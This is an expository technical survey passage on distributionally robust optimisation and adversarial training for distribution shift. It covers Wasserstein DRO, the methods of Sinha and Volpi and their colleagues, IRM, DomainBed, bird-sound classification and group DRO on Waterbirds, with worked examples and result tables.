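Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, then tried to close this gap. They took five robust networks and trained each against the 2-Wasserstein adversary for up to 20 more passes through the original images. Accuracy under the distributional attack rose for all five, by 1.2 to 9.7 percentage points. Under the pointwise attack, it rose by two to three points for the two networks previously trained only on CIFAR-10, and fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three trained with extra data. Clean accuracy fell for all five, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. These figures all come from the usual CIFAR-10 test images, so they are little evidence of how the networks perform under natural shifts.

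In linear regression the effect of p can be written down exactly. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, prove that for p of 2 or more the worst-case squared error is

max (1/n) Σ (|eᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖\*)², with the maximum over budgets tᵢ ≥ 0 satisfying (t₁^p + … + t_n^p)/n ≤ ε^p

Here eᵢ is the model's error on example i, and ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. If p is infinite, every tᵢ equals ε and the formula reduces to ordinary adversarial training. If p is 2, the formula becomes (root-mean-square error + ε‖w‖\*)². When changes to the inputs are measured in the l-infinity norm, minimising this is equivalent to the square-root Lasso, a regression method that statisticians developed for other reasons. If p is less than 2, the worst case is infinite, because the squared error grows faster than the p-th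 power of the distance an input moves.

Suppose the model's errors on two examples are 1 and 3, with ‖w‖\* = 1 and ε = 0.5. The mean squared error is 5 without perturbation. The pointwise adversary raises it to 7.25. The 2-Wasserstein adversary raises it to 7.49 by moving the example with the larger error by 0.67 and the other by only 0.22. With this loss, the 2-Wasserstein adversary moves the examples that the model already fits worst the furthest.

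### A price for alterations

Sinha and colleagues avoid searching over all distributions in a Wasserstein ball, which looks impossible for a neural network, by penalising the adversary by γ for each unit of transport. They measure transport by the squared l2 distance c(z, z′) and do not take the square root of the total, so a W₂ radius of 0.1 corresponds to a limit r of 0.01.

Let Q be any distribution within budget r of D, and choose a coupling of the two whose average cost is at most r. (If no coupling attains the lowest cost, one can come as close as necessary.) Adding and subtracting the price gives

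E_Q[L(z′)] = E[L(z′) − γc(z, z′)] + γE[c(z, z′)]

The last term is at most γr. The first is at most the average of

φ_γ(z) = max over z′ of L(z′) − γc(z, z′)

because φ_γ(z) is the best the adversary can do from z after paying. So for every price γ ≥ 0,

worst expected loss within budget r ≤ γr + E_D[φ_γ(z)]

A duality theorem shows that the two sides are equal at the best choice of γ. In the four-point example, r is 0.01, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. At γ = 25, the penalty for moving the first input by 0.2 is 25 × 0.04 = 1, which equals the adversary's gain from the error. For every other input, the penalty for crossing the boundary exceeds the gain. So φ_γ is 0 at all four inputs and the bound is 25 × 0.01 = 0.25, which matches the 25% error rate in the table. Sinha and colleagues state the theorem for continuous losses. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees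 for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, give a more general version that covers the discontinuous loss used here.

Sinha and colleagues then fix γ and minimise the average of φ_γ over the training data. Each step resembles ordinary adversarial training in that it perturbs a training example, here by gradient ascent on L − γc, and updates the weights on the result. But there is no fixed limit ε on the size of the perturbation. At the maximum, the gradient of the loss equals 2γ times the displacement, so an example moves further where the loss is steep.

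A large γ also makes the worst alteration easy to find. The squared distance has a curvature of 2 in every direction, so subtracting γ times it lowers the curvature of the objective by 2γ. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds B, the curvature of the objective is at most B − 2γ, which is negative when γ is greater than B/2. The objective is then concave and has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Since there is only one worst alteration, Danskin's theorem also applies without the problem of ties that Latorre and colleagues raised.

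This has several drawbacks. The loss must be smooth in the input, which rules out the common ReLU activation. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst alteration for ReLU networks is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it. The argument also fails for the l-infinity norm, the usual choice for images, because that norm does not add curvature in every direction. A large γ also means a small budget, and the budget corresponding to a given γ is known only after training. Liu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex minEmax problems*, note that this form of duality holds only for finite p, so it does not cover ordinary adversarial training.

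Staib and Jegelka keep the budget fixed instead. Their algorithm stores a separate allowance for each training example and adjusts it during training. The fastest version needs only one gradient step per example, like the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, but has no comparable guarantee of finding the worst case.

### The certificate

Inequalities of this kind let Sinha and colleagues certify a trained network. With high probability over the draw of the training set,

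worst expected loss within budget r of the true D ≤ γr + training average of φ_γ + sampling error

The bound holds for every r and is tightest when r is the average squared distance that the adversary moves the training examples. Suppose γ is 2, the average of φ_γ is 0.1 and the average squared distance is 0.05. Ignoring sampling error, the expected loss is at most 0.2 under any distribution within a budget of 0.05, and at most 0.3 within a budget of 0.1.

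The sampling error shrinks as 1/√n but grows with the complexity of the model. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it can become prohibitively large for deep networks, and they leave it out of their plots. The duality bound can be applied directly to a particular set of test images with no sampling error, but calculating it still requires the true maximum of L − γc for each image.

### Experiments on digits and a balancing task

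On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues chose a penalty that made the inner problem concave for 98% of the training images. Every method they tried had at least 99% accuracy on clean images. Under PGD attacks, every form of adversarial training made fewer errors than ERM, and theirs made the fewest. When they halved the penalty, concavity failed for more than 10% of the images and the methods became hard to tell apart. Against large l-infinity attacks, their method did worse than methods trained with that norm.

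Staib and Jegelka also used MNIST, with l-infinity alterations and ε = 0.1, but got a different ranking. ERM was worst, as expected. Their multi-step distributional method beat that of Sinha and colleagues, but ordinary adversarial training with an iterated attack beat both. They suggest that the distributional algorithms may not have reached their optimum, or that a model trained against the stronger adversary tolerates more pointwise loss. The test also favoured ordinary adversarial training because it used the same kind of pointwise attack as that method's training. As they raised p from 2 to 7, the allowances of individual examples clustered around 0.1 and the results approached those of one-step adversarial training, as the theory predicts.

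The MNIST comparisons concern attacks, but Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the environment changed without an attacker. They trained a simulated agent to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The robust version trained with adversarial changes to the state after each move. They then tested both versions with the pole's mass doubled, its length halved or gravity five times as strong. The table gives the average number of steps before failure, up to a maximum of 400.

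| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

In three easier environments both agents reached 400. The experiment is evidence that worst-case training can help without an attacker, and here it did not reduce performance in the original environment. But the task is unusually favourable to this kind of training. The state consisted of the pole's angle and its rate of change, and heavier poles or stronger gravity alter those same numbers from one moment to the next, so the perturbations in training resembled the later change. By contrast, a small change to each of the thousands of pixels in a photograph seldom resembles a change of scene.

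### From the training sample to its source

The robust loss is guaranteed to bound the loss on a new distribution only if that distribution lies inside the ball. The ball is centred on the training sample, and even the true distribution that produced the sample may be some distance away. Staib and Jegelka account for this distance with the triangle inequality. If the true distribution is within ε₁ of the sample, training with a radius of ε₁ + ε₂ gives robustness to alterations of size ε₂ on the true distribution.

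In high dimensions ε₁ can be very large. The bound that Bai and colleagues used in 2023 shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m) for N examples with m dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, and 50,000^(−1/3072) is about 0.996, so the bound for 50,000 images is less than half a percent smaller than the bound for one. Real photographs vary along far fewer directions, so the true distance probably falls faster, but it may still be larger than an ε of 8/255.

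Other guarantees avoid the problem by comparing worst cases directly. Birrell and Shen bound the gap between the lowest achievable worst-case loss on the sample and on the true distribution. Apart from a term for the complexity of the model class, the chance that the gap exceeds s in a given direction is at most exp(−2ns²/β²), where n is the sample size and β is the largest possible loss. With n = 50,000, β = 1 and s = 0.01, this bound is about 0.00005. Their results also cover softer limits, which allow alterations outside the ε-ball but impose a growing penalty on them.

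Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove central limit theorems for estimates of the lowest worst-case risk that any classifier could reach. The first shows that the sample estimate has approximately normal fluctuations around its expected value. The second, for a smoothed version of the risk, centres the fluctuations on the true value, as a confidence interval requires. Both theorems allow the classifier to be any function, so they do not describe the error of a particular trained network.

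For linear regression, Stefansson and colleagues show that a radius shrinking like 1/√n is enough to make the prediction error at the training inputs shrink at the same rate, and that the radius can be set without knowing how noisy the outputs are. Such a radius protects against random variation in the training sample. The changes caused by an attacker or a new scanner do not get smaller as the training set grows, so protecting against them requires a fixed radius.

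### When a real shift lies inside the ball

All of these guarantees assume that the training examples are drawn independently from one source. They extend robustness to new data from that source, but they do not show whether the distribution of data from a different hospital or camera is within ε of it.

Because the labels are fixed, every label shift falls outside the ball, as Kim and Kwon point out. If flu cases rise from 10% to 11% of a clinic's patients, no coupling can match the new distribution to the old one without changing some patients' labels, so the distance between them is infinite. Bounding the loss for each class separately and weighting the bounds by the new proportions partly fixes this, but no such fix works when the correct label for the same input changes.

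Distance in pixels is also a poor measure of how much a picture has changed. Take a digit 1 drawn as a white bar, 20 pixels tall and three wide, on a black background. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, a person would hardly notice, but 20 pixels turn from white to black and 20 from black to white. The l-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible, while Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 on MNIST images. The l2 distance is √40, or about 6.3, and the average MNIST image has an l2 norm of 9.2.

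The distance between whole data sets can be smaller than this, because a coupling may match the moved bar with a different training image. If the training set already contains digits in every position, moving them all by one pixel may leave the distribution almost unchanged. That is a good argument for ordinary data augmentation with shifted images, which adversarial training with a small pixel limit does not supply. Another possible remedy is to measure distance in a network's internal features instead of in pixels.

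When a shift does lie inside the ball, the bound may be too loose to be useful. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network had an error of 54.2% under PGD, so if a new camera changes no pixel by more than 8/255, we could at best conclude that the network's error will not exceed about 54%. Even if the new camera doubled the ordinary network's error from 4.8% to 9.6%, that would still be lower than the robust network's 12.7% error before the change.

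An upper bound on loss does not determine which of two models will do better on a particular shift. In the example with two inputs, adversarial training selected the weights (3, 1) over (5, −1), but under a drift of (+0.5, −0.5) the second model does better, with a margin of 7 against 5.

The worst distribution also depends on the model. Whenever the weights change, T changes, and the adversary moves the data towards the new model's weak points. A new scanner, by contrast, produces the same images whichever model processes them. Worst-case training is a sensible precaution if only the size of the coming shift is known, but if its direction is known, it makes more sense to train on that direction.

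### Altered training data

In one situation the deployment distribution lies inside the ball by assumption. Tao, Feng and colleagues, in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021), consider an attacker who slightly alters correctly labelled training images so that a model trained on them fails on normal ones. If the attacker moves no image by more than ε, the altered data are within a W∞ distance of ε from the clean data. Distance is symmetric, so the clean data are also within ε of the altered data. It follows that

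loss on clean data ≤ worst-case loss around the altered data

Adversarial training on the altered images minimises the right-hand side. The shift is from altered training data to unaltered test data, the reverse of the usual attack.

Tao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and ε = 8/255. Ordinary training on clean images gave 94.62% accuracy on clean test images, but training on altered images reduced this to between 9.40% and 61.35%. Adversarial training on the altered images gave between 82.84% and 86.74%, about the same as the 85.18% it gave on clean ones. Training with random noise of the same size helped very little. One of the attacks added a fixed random pattern to every image of a class. Ordinary training on those images gave 10.12% accuracy, no better than guessing, apparently because the network had learned to recognise the patterns instead of the objects.

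The bound requires the defender's ε to be at least as large as the attacker's. In a separate test with l2 alterations of size 0.5, however, the best defences used an ε of only about 0.1 to 0.4. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so the ε that works best can be smaller than the theorem requires.

Tao and colleagues also show how much the results depend on the shape of the perturbation set. They used a two-class data set in which each image has an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either part alone determines the label. An ordinary network scored 99.9%, but only 49.1% when the digits were random, so it had ignored the photographs. Earlier researchers had used adversarial training with a limit of 0.3 on every pixel and got 51.6%. Tao and colleagues let the digit change completely but kept the photograph fixed. Their network scored 91.3% on the original test and 91.2% with random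 digits. They could choose this perturbation set because they already knew which half of the image would become unreliable.

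## Volpi et al.: adversarial examples as substitutes for an unseen domain

A company that trains a car's vision system on images from one city cannot photograph every other city and season in which people will drive. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, tried to make up for the missing images with adversarial examples. Their setting has no attacker. They kept the objective of Sinha and colleagues, which penalises an adversary for each alteration, but changed how it measures distance.

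### Distance in learned features

Volpi and colleagues measure distance in the network's last hidden layer instead of in pixels. Write g(x) for the output of that layer, which the final layer turns into class scores. Moving an image x to x′ costs

c(x, x′) = ½‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²

As before, the adversary cannot change the label. A grey digit and the same digit in colour can differ at every pixel and still have similar features, so colouring a digit may count as a very small change by the adversary.

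Earlier work had found that distances between learned features usually track visual similarity. But here the features come from a network trained only on the source domain. If that network confuses some 4s with 9s, the formula allows the adversary to turn a 4 into something that looks like a 9, with little change in its features, and keep the label "4".

When the price γ is high, the worst case has a simple form. The best alteration is then small, and the penalised worst-case loss is approximately

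L + ‖∇L‖²/(2γ), with the gradient taken with respect to the features

For cross-entropy loss, this gradient is the average of the final layer's weight vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the correct class's weight vector. Suppose there are two classes with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the squared norm of the gradient is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.5, or 25 times as large. The extra term therefore acts mostly on images the network is unsure about.

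### A training set that grows

Training alternates between fitting the network and making harder images for it:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way for a fixed number of steps (100 in the digit experiments).
2. Draw images from the current training set. For each one, take 15 steps of gradient ascent on the loss minus γ times the cost.
3. Add the altered images to the training set under their original labels.
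4. Do all this K times, then train on the enlarged set.

Unlike in PGD training, the altered images stay in the training set with the originals, so the network also trains on images that fooled earlier versions of itself. Step 2 can start from an image altered in an earlier round, so images can move further from the source domain with each round.

The penalty γ determines how far the imagined domain lies from the training domain, and nobody knows the right distance in advance. Volpi and colleagues therefore train seven networks, with γ ranging from 1 down to 0.000001, and classify each test image with the network that is most confident on it. They report that this raised accuracy further in several tests. Choosing by confidence is a rule of thumb, since a network can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar images, and it is hard to apply to tasks other than classification.

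### Digits

Volpi and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested them on four other datasets: SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds), SYN (computer-generated digits) and USPS (handwritten digits from US mail). The table gives accuracy for single networks. The last column covers all 44 combinations of γ and K that they tried.

| Test set | ERM | K = 4, γ = 1 | Range over all settings |
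|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3% | 33.5% | 28.4–34.6% |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 58.4% | 53.9–60.1% |
| SYN | 40.6% | 44.1% | 40.5–45.0% |
| USPS | 78.9% | 76.8% | 75.8–78.8% |

The gains on the first three are modest, and the network still misreads two thirds of house numbers, too many for it to be of much use. On USPS, every setting did worse than ERM. USPS digits look much like MNIST digits, and Volpi and colleagues suggest that preparing for distant domains somewhat reduces accuracy on close ones.

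More rounds generally helped, but γ made little difference. With four rounds, raising γ ten-billion-fold, from its lowest value to its highest, changed accuracy on SVHN only from 32.8% to 34.0%. The gain therefore cannot depend much on the intended radius of the worst case.

Volpi et al. also compared their method with ADDA, which adapts a network to a known target domain using unlabelled images from it. ADDA was clearly better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M, but worse on SYN even when it had many target images. When unlabelled images from the new domain are available, using adversarial examples in their place is therefore not always the best option.

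### Street scenes

The second experiment used SYNTHIA, a collection of simulated street images. The network had to assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. Volpi and colleagues trained each network on 900 images from one place in one condition, such as a highway at night, and tested it in two other places under five conditions each. They scored it by mean intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions for a class overlap, divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes.

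All five networks trained on highway images improved in all ten tests. For the one trained on night-time highway images, the average score rose from 13.1 to 21.8. Volpi and colleagues explain that ordinary training on night images strongly biases the network towards dark scenes, and that the altered images help to remove this bias.

For networks trained in a city modelled on New York, the method raised the average score from 16.6 to 19.9 with foggy training images, though scores fell on three of the ten tests. With spring images, it lowered the average from 20.2 to 17.9, and scores fell on nine tests. Of the ten ordinarily trained networks, the one trained on the highway at night had the lowest average and the one trained on the city in spring had the highest. As with the digits, the method helped most where ordinary training did badly and could lower scores where ordinary training already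 did well.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Volpi and colleagues had only one source domain, so they had to create variation themselves, using adversarial examples. Researchers in domain generalisation usually have several source domains, with each example labelled by domain. They can compare the domains and try to train a model that relies only on what stays the same across them.

The best-known method is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give its objective as follows. Split the network into a representation Φ, which computes features, and a classifier β on top of it. Then minimise

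the sum over domains e of Rₑ(β·Φ), where β must minimise Rₑ(β·Φ) in every domain e separately

Rₑ is the average loss in domain e. The constraint rules out features that call for a different classifier in each domain.

Colored MNIST, a standard test, shows how this works. The label records whether a digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in another and only 10% in the test domain. A model trained with ERM relies on colour because it predicts the label better than shape does in training.

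The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice people use a penalty. They multiply the network's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and measure how the loss in each domain would change if w moved. If the classifier is optimal in that domain, the slope is zero. The objective, called IRMv1, is

the sum over domains of Rₑ + λ(slope of Rₑ in w at w = 1)²

Suppose a network uses only colour and assigns its answer a probability of 0.85, the average of the true frequencies in the two training domains (0.90 and 0.80). With logistic loss, its score is log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, and the slope is the score times the difference between the predicted probability and the true frequency. That is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087 in the first domain and +0.087 in the second. The slopes cancel in the pooled data, so ERM does not adjust the output. IRMv1 squares each slope before adding them, so they cannot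 cancel. A network that uses only shape can assign a probability of 0.75, which matches the true frequency in both domains, so its penalty is zero. It is less accurate than the colour network in training, but its accuracy in the test domain is 75%, compared with 10% for the colour network.

The penalty is useful only if the misleading feature's correlation with the label varies between the source domains. If colour matched the label 90% of the time in both domains, the penalty could be zero for the colour network too. Xin and colleagues cite proofs that IRMv1 can still rely on misleading features when there are too few training domains, and that it can fail badly even in simple models.

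### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020 researchers had proposed many methods of domain generalisation, each with supporting experiments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their test bed, DomainBed, uses the same data splits, kind of network and number of random tuning trials for every method. ERM, which trains on the pooled source domains, did about as well as the specialised methods.

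Xin and colleagues reprint the project's results for six data sets. ERM averages 70.9%, IRM 70.6% and group DRO 70.1%. The best method, CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across domains, reaches 71.8%.

Results also depend on how researchers choose a method's settings. Someone preparing for an unseen domain can tune only on the source domains, but many experiments tune on the test domain. On Colored MNIST, ERM scores 52.0% when tuned on the source domains and 58.5% when tuned on the test domain.

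Later work suggests that how well a method does depends on the kind of shift. Ye and colleagues (2022), whose benchmark Xin and colleagues adopt, distinguish diversity shift, where new values of a feature appear (sketches after cartoons), from correlation shift, where the relationship between a familiar feature, such as colour, and the label changes. They found that methods that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. IRM follows this pattern only loosely. In Xin and colleagues' table, it beats ERM by 11.7 points on Colored MNIST and does slightly worse than ERM on two data sets with diversity shift. On NICO, which contains photographs of objects in varying contexts, it beats ERM by 1.2 points in that table but loses by 3.8 in a table based on an earlier version of the same benchmark. This 5-point difference is larger than many of the improvements claimed in this field.

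### Alterations shared within a domain

Xin and colleagues looked for a version of adversarial training that would behave more like IRM. By the dual-norm rule, ordinary adversarial training with a small ε adds roughly this penalty to the loss:

ε × (average of ‖∇ₓL‖ over images)

They instead add the same alteration to every image in a domain, choosing it to raise the domain's average loss. The penalty becomes

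ε × ‖average of ∇ₓL over the domain‖

Suppose brightening a certain pixel raises the loss of one image at a rate of 1 and lowers the loss of another at the same rate. The average size of the gradient is 1, but the average gradient is 0, so a shared alteration cannot raise the average loss by changing that pixel. It can do so only through features the images have in common. In photographs of animals on grass, those features are more likely to belong to the grass than to the animals. IRMv1 penalises a similar average over each domain, in which each gradient is multiplied by the image it came from.

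The table compares test accuracy on Colored MNIST, NICO, PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras at different sites). Xin and colleagues ran the four adversarial methods themselves and took the ERM and IRM figures from earlier benchmarks.

| Method | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
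| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 42.0% |
| One alteration per image | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| Priced alterations (Sinha et al.) | 57.9% | 68.2% | 80.4% | 26.1% |
| Growing training set (Volpi et al.) | 56.3% | 69.5% | 80.2% | 41.2% |
| One alteration per domain | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |

Sharing the alteration gives a large gain on Colored MNIST and at most half a point elsewhere. The large gain also depends on tuning with the test domain; when tuned on the source domains, the shared alteration scores 52.1% and ERM 52.0%. In a more direct test of the explanation, Xin and colleagues trained on photographs whose backgrounds matched the object and tested on photographs with random backgrounds. Accuracy was 72.6%, against 71.9% for ERM, so most of any reliance ERM had on backgrounds probably remained.

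Volpi and colleagues' method did worse than ERM on all four data sets. Unlike their own experiments, these tests used several source domains, and the researchers who tuned the method were proposing a rival one. But Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, also found it well below ERM on NICO, at 66.6% against 73.2%, although they used only a third as many ascent steps. The gains on digits and simulated streets do not seem to carry over to these benchmarks.

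Wang and colleagues also use the same alteration for every image in a domain, and they restrict its structure. Backgrounds such as grass or snow are repetitive, so it should take few numbers to describe an alteration aimed at them. One of their methods, LDAT, builds each colour channel of the alteration as the product of two thin matrices. For a 224 by 224 pixel image and a rank of 10, this takes 4,480 numbers per channel instead of 50,176. Their other method, MAT, uses a weighted average of up to 20 alterations.

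MAT allows the same alterations as the method of Xin and colleagues, because a weighted average of alterations smaller than ε is itself an alteration smaller than ε. Any difference in the two methods' results must come from how they search for those alterations.

Across five data sets, ERM averaged 63.9%, ordinary adversarial training 64.3%, LDAT 69.1% and MAT 72.2%. Most of the improvement again comes from Colored MNIST with tuning on the test domain, where MAT raised accuracy from 28.1% to 65.4%. Wang and colleagues tested Colored MNIST only on the domain where colour misleads. Without that data set, MAT leads ERM by 1.0 point and LDAT by 0.5.

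Wang and colleagues also give a proof for a linear classifier, but the result is weaker than their conclusion. They show that a lower bound on the classifier's reliance on the misleading feature need not grow as the correlation in training gets stronger. The actual reliance could still grow, because a lower bound doesn't limit how high it can go.

### Attacks treated as domains

Methods can also travel from domain generalisation to defence. To defend a network against several attacks at once, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, treat each type of attack as a domain. Unaltered images form one domain, images altered by PGD under the l2 norm another, and so on. To the average loss they add a penalty from a method called risk extrapolation (REx):

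average loss over domains + β × variance of the loss across domains

Suppose one network has losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 against three attacks, and another has a loss of 0.41 against each. The average losses are 0.40 and 0.41, so the first network is better if training minimises only the average. The first network's losses have a variance of 0.027, and the second's have none. If training minimises the average plus β times the variance, with β = 1, the totals are 0.427 and 0.41, so the second network is better.

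Ibrahim and colleagues count an image as correctly classified only if the network withstands every attack in a collection, including some it did not train on. By this measure, accuracy rose from 3.4% with the best earlier defence to 25.9% on MNIST, and from 16.9% to 23.5% on CIFAR-10. The network often lost some accuracy on unaltered images and on the weaker attacks.

That tradeoff makes sense against an attacker but is harder to justify for hospital scanners. If most hospitals use the same scanner model, lowering accuracy on it to match the accuracy on a rare one could harm more patients than it helps.

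### Bird sounds

Most of the data sets so far were built as tests. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues studied a shift that ecologists meet in their work. Training recordings usually come from people who point a microphone at one bird, whereas monitoring stations record everything around them, including wind, distant calls and several species at once. They trained on the first kind and tested on the second, at seven sites or regions with between 21 and 132 species.

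The experiments used two networks, ConvNeXt and AudioProtoPNet, which share most of their structure. Both take a spectrogram as input, an image of how much energy a sound has at each pitch over time. In adversarial training, one gradient step altered the spectrogram to raise the loss, and the network learned to give similar answers for the original and altered versions. The training also perturbed the network's weights in a harmful direction. Ordinary training used the same data augmentation without these additions.

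Heinrich and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 using field recordings from an eighth site. This is fairer than tuning on the test domain, but it still gives some information about the shift. They measured performance by cmAP, which scores how well the network ranks clips containing each species above clips without it, averaged over species. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Network | Training | Average | Amazon Basin | Hawaii | NIPS4Bplus |
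|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| ConvNeXt | Adversarial | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| AudioProtoPNet | Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| AudioProtoPNet | Adversarial | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

The average covers all seven test sets. The gain was largest in the noisy Amazon recordings and absent or negligible in Hawaii and on NIPS4Bplus, where ordinary training already did well. The accuracy of the most confident prediction rose less, from 56% to 57% for ConvNeXt and from 54% to 57% for AudioProtoPNet.

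Heinrich and colleagues also estimated the size of each shift and found that larger shifts tended to go with larger gains. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the version in the table and 0.75 for one that attacks the network's internal features. With only seven data sets, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this is weak evidence at most. They also report the best of five training runs, chosen by validation loss, without error bars, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret.

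It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from altering the inputs. At the eighth site, ConvNeXt scored 0.47 with ordinary training, 0.53 with adversarial training at ε = 0.001, and 0.56 at ε = 0.1. About two thirds of the gain therefore appeared when the inputs had hardly changed, and the weight perturbation may account for much of it. Heinrich and colleagues do not report a test that separates the effects of the input and weight perturbations.

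The networks were also far from secure. When Heinrich and colleagues attacked them with ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.05, half the size used in training, every network lost most of its performance, much as the one-step network of Mądry and colleagues had on CIFAR-10. Such networks would be unsuitable where security matters, but they would still be preferable to the ordinary one for counting birds in the Amazon.

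## The Waterbirds data set: when a misleading correlation changes

Most photographs of ducks show water and most photographs of woodpeckers show trees, so a network can classify many birds correctly from the background alone. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a data set called Waterbirds to measure what happens when that correlation no longer holds. It consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of lakes, oceans and forests. The task is to decide whether each bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or mallard, or a landbird.

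In the training set, 95% of landbirds appear on land and 95% of waterbirds appear on water. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists the sizes of the four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The test set has 5,794 images (*Peel, Don't Whack*, 2026), with half the birds of each kind on land and half on water. A classifier that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training images but only 50% of the test images, because it gets every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong.

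Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. They usually weight average accuracy by each group's share of the training data, so the average can hide poor accuracy in a small group. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

### Reweighting the training images

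DRO can prepare a model for such a shift by changing how much each training image counts. An adversary gives image i a weight rᵢ, which cannot be negative, and the weights must average 1. The model then minimises the weighted loss under the worst weights. An f-divergence limits how uneven the weights can be:

(f(r₁) + … + f(r_n))/n ≤ δ

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For example, f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence.

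Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that this can return the same classifier as ERM. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The best the adversary can do is to raise the weight of all misclassified images equally. With the Pearson divergence, a model with an ordinary error rate of e then has a worst-case error rate of

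e + √(δe(1 − e))

until this reaches 1. The result depends only on e and rises with it, so the model with the fewest ordinary errors also has the best worst case.

Suppose two models each misclassify 5% of the Waterbirds training images. One misclassifies every minority image, while the other's errors are spread evenly over the four groups. With δ = 0.25, both have a worst-case error of 15.9%, so this form of DRO gives no reason to prefer the second.

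In practice, people train with a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues show that with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, the solutions still include the best classifier for the training distribution. For binary classification with limited data, they show that any solution of the reweighted problem also solves an ERM problem with a steeper loss. This classifier may differ from the one ordinary ERM gives, mainly because it is more sensitive to outliers such as mislabelled images.

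Their remedy is to have the user divide the data into groups and to require equal weights within each group. The adversary can then change the proportions of the groups but cannot single out the errors inside them. For small δ, the worst-case error becomes

e + √δ × (standard deviation of the error rate across groups)

with each group weighted by its size. The model that fails on every minority image still has a worst-case error of 15.9%, but the figure for the other model falls to 5%. The groups supply the missing information about which shifts to expect.

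On a letter-recognition task with the classes as groups, Hu and colleagues measured a worst-case error of 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for ungrouped DRO and 22.5% for grouped DRO. Grouping raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. The evaluation used the same groups and δ as training, which favours the grouped method.

### Group DRO and regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues removed the limit δ and trained neural networks with group DRO, which minimises the largest of the groups' average losses. This covers every mixture of the groups, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest of them. Their algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each image's effect on the network by its group's weight. It needs group labels only during training.

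With standard settings, the method brought much less than it could. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Regularisation | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong l2 penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

A large network can fit every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, which makes it nearly optimal for both objectives. The errors appear only on new images. With standard settings, group DRO still raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds. But it gave no improvement on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, where both methods scored 41.1%.

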